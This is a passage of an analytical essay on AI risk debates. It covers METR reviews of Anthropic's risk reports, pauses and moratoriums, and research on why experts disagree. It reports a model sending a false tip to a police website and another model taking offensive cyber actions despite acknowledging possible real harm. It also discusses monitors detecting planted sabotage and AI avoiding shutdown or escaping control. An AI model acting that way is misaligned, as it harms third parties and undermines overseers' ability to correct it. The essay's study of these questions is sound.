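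Releasing a model can also provide evidence that it is safe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and became more confident that the risk was low because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of AI automating research. METR thought the report didn't establish that the risk was very low, but that evidence gathered after release supported the claim that it was.

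But people can only correct mistakes they notice. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026).

In a follow-up on the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude had kept to the exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never concealed evidence. These findings are reassuring about how far the models would go. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation, it still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. So a mistaken belief that the targets were imaginary doesn't fully explain what it did.

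A good safety record with today's models may not carry over to more capable ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards would fail.

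Their reason matters more here than their conclusion because it affects whether models stay safe as they improve. Better supervision might keep up with better models if they are safe because people catch their mistakes, but if they are safe because they are weak, every improvement removes some of the protection.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as it did last year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found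 most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check all the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, and its listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. Such a change would make earlier corrections a poor guide.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for evidence that would change their minds. Half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, and half were experts worried about AI. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

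One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if this were demonstrated, while those already concerned would be reassured if AI progressed for years without it. But they expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the disagreement by only about 5%.

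No experiment can prove that an irreversible mistake is impossible, so evidence will have to build up gradually. Researchers could plant misbehaviour in successive models and record how much of it the monitors catch and how quickly. If detection keeps up as the models become more capable, that would strengthen the case for learning by trial and error. The case for control before release would get stronger if detection fell behind, or if a model resisted shutdown in a controlled test and its makers couldn't fix the problem.

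### Is temporary control still stasis?

Many people in the safety camp want to delay advanced AI but not ban it forever. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts when people should build AI that does better science than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon".

A delay would still be stasist while it lasted, but its supporters may have a dynamist goal. Someone who accepts Manheim's argument could want a delay to give people time to agree on rules, and then want the experiments to resume.

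Past restrictions show how much the condition for ending them matters. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again twenty months later. Investigators had identified particular faults, so Boeing knew what it had to fix. David Kessler's moratorium on breast implants required manufacturers to show that the implants were generally safe, which is much harder to demonstrate than a repair, and it lasted until 2006.

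An AI pause would be closer to the grounding of the 737 MAX if developers could resume once their monitors caught a stated share of planted sabotage attempts. Developers could dispute the figure, but they would know when they had reached it.

A temporary restriction may also create powers that outlast it. Nielsen points out that surveillance has helped make flying and nuclear materials safer, but also gives the people who watch power over those they watch. He wants technical limits on that power, so that nobody has to trust the authorities to restrain themselves. For example, encryption could let someone screen a synthetic DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of it. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build such limits into surveillance in general.

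Historians could test the fear that temporary controls become permanent by comparing past moratoriums on technology. They would need to record how precisely each moratorium defined the condition for ending it, how long it lasted, and whether the danger had passed by then. If moratoriums with vague conditions usually lasted very long, calling a restriction "temporary" would be weak evidence that it will end soon. Supporters of an AI pause can give better evidence that they intend it to be temporary by naming in advance the result that would make them end it.

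### Attitude, instrument and effect

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether a proposal is dynamist or stasist. Some judge it by its supporters' attitude, and others by the rules it would create or its likely effect.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, and their presence would make it possible to verify promises about the pace of development.

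Amodei's attitude looks like that of a dynamist who makes an exception, since he has said he would rather improve the methods of control than slow down. A less sympathetic reader might answer that wanting to set the pace of change makes him a technocrat.

A commitment to slow AI development could be dynamist or stasist, depending on details that the companies would have to settle. Evaluators who can publish their findings act as critics, and one company's promise to slow down leaves its rivals free to go faster, so both of these features fit dynamism. A rule that held all the leading companies to one pace would be stasist, because no rival could show that a faster pace was safe.

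The effect is even harder to predict. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. If that is right, competition would continue much as before and the public would feel safer than it should. A binding agreement might preserve people's ability to correct AI, or it might delay useful products without any benefit.

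| Classify by | Label for the pacing proposal | What would change the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | Dynamist with an exception | Amodei keeps asking for limits after control methods have caught up |
| Instrument | Dynamist if each company sets its own pace, stasist if all must share one | The terms of the agreement |
| Effect | Dynamist if it prevents a final mistake, stasist if the mistake was correctable | Evidence about the danger and about whether companies comply |

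Postrel uses more than one of these methods, since her five characteristics concern rules but she also judges people by their attitude to mistakes.

The instrument is the best starting point for classifying a proposal, because anyone can read a bill. The supporters' attitude then helps distinguish technocrats from reactionaries. The likely effect matters most for deciding whether a proposal is wise, but it is a poor basis for a label because people who disagree about the danger won't agree on the effect. Researchers could test this by asking several people to classify the same twenty proposals by each method and comparing how often they agree. High agreement would show that a method is usable, but not that it captures what matters about a proposal.

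### Do people disagree about values or about the future?

Postrel's scheme predicts that people divide over what they value. Three groups of researchers have studied what divides people over AI and found that the divisions are more complicated than that.

In an essay first published in 2023, Bristow and colleagues, who collected no data, thought that safety and ethics researchers disagreed partly because they assigned different probabilities to AI escaping human control. They also thought the groups had different values. Safety researchers mostly wanted to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers gave priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Neither of these values is obviously dynamist or stasist. Both groups also seemed to fear that flaws built into AI today would be hard to reverse later, so doubts about whether mistakes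 can be corrected aren't limited to people who expect extinction.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, after emailing 1,090. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent with drives of its own. Agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" averaged 3.4 out of 5 among those who wanted advanced AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Only 17% of all the experts agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

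These results suggest that experts disagree more about what AI is like than about whether progress is good. Field also thinks that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI more capable than people), 15% thought humans could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and when Field gave participants a short passage on AI to read, their opinions barely changed. The sample is also small. Field's averages for safety researchers are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven answered those questions.

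*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for contradictions between them.

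The table shows each type's share of the disagreements. The figures in brackets show each type's share of the premises, which is the share of disagreements to expect if people disagreed about every premise equally.

| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) | 11% (17%) |
| Jobs | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (16%) |
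| Human relationships | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) | 33% (26%) |

Definitions account for most of the remaining differences. The figures include only basic disagreements, from which others follow, except for the figure on values in relationships, which includes all disagreements.

On existential risk, speakers mostly disagreed about how AI would develop and what it would cause. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and thinks many good AI systems could counter a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks an existential mistake allows no second chance, so they too disagree about whether mistakes can be corrected.

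Values accounted for a larger share of the disagreement about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her results but doubted that an artificial companion could provide what people value in a human one. Religious critics make a similar objection, and better data on loneliness wouldn't answer it. However, the sample for this topic was small, so the larger share could be due to chance.

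The podcast's guests are mostly scientists and technologists, so their arguments can't represent the whole public debate. The method also examines the reasons people give, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated values. They add that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, who argued for weeks, also differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

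Those participants did have something like different outlooks. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also had different habits of reasoning, which are neither values nor simple beliefs about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

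Postrel might say the same of the belief that mistakes are correctable, which Koçak and colleagues would count as a belief about facts, causes or the future. If people expect AI's mistakes to be correctable because they already trust trial and error, a study could find forecasts that differ because people's outlooks differ.

An experiment could test whether accelerationists and safety advocates disagree mainly about facts or about what they want. Researchers could ask both groups to choose between requiring a licence for advanced AI and imposing liability after harm, first supposing that society would recover from any accident and then supposing that one accident could be final. If the groups made the same choices under each supposition, their disagreement would be mainly about facts. If they still chose differently, Postrel's categories would reflect a real difference in what they want.
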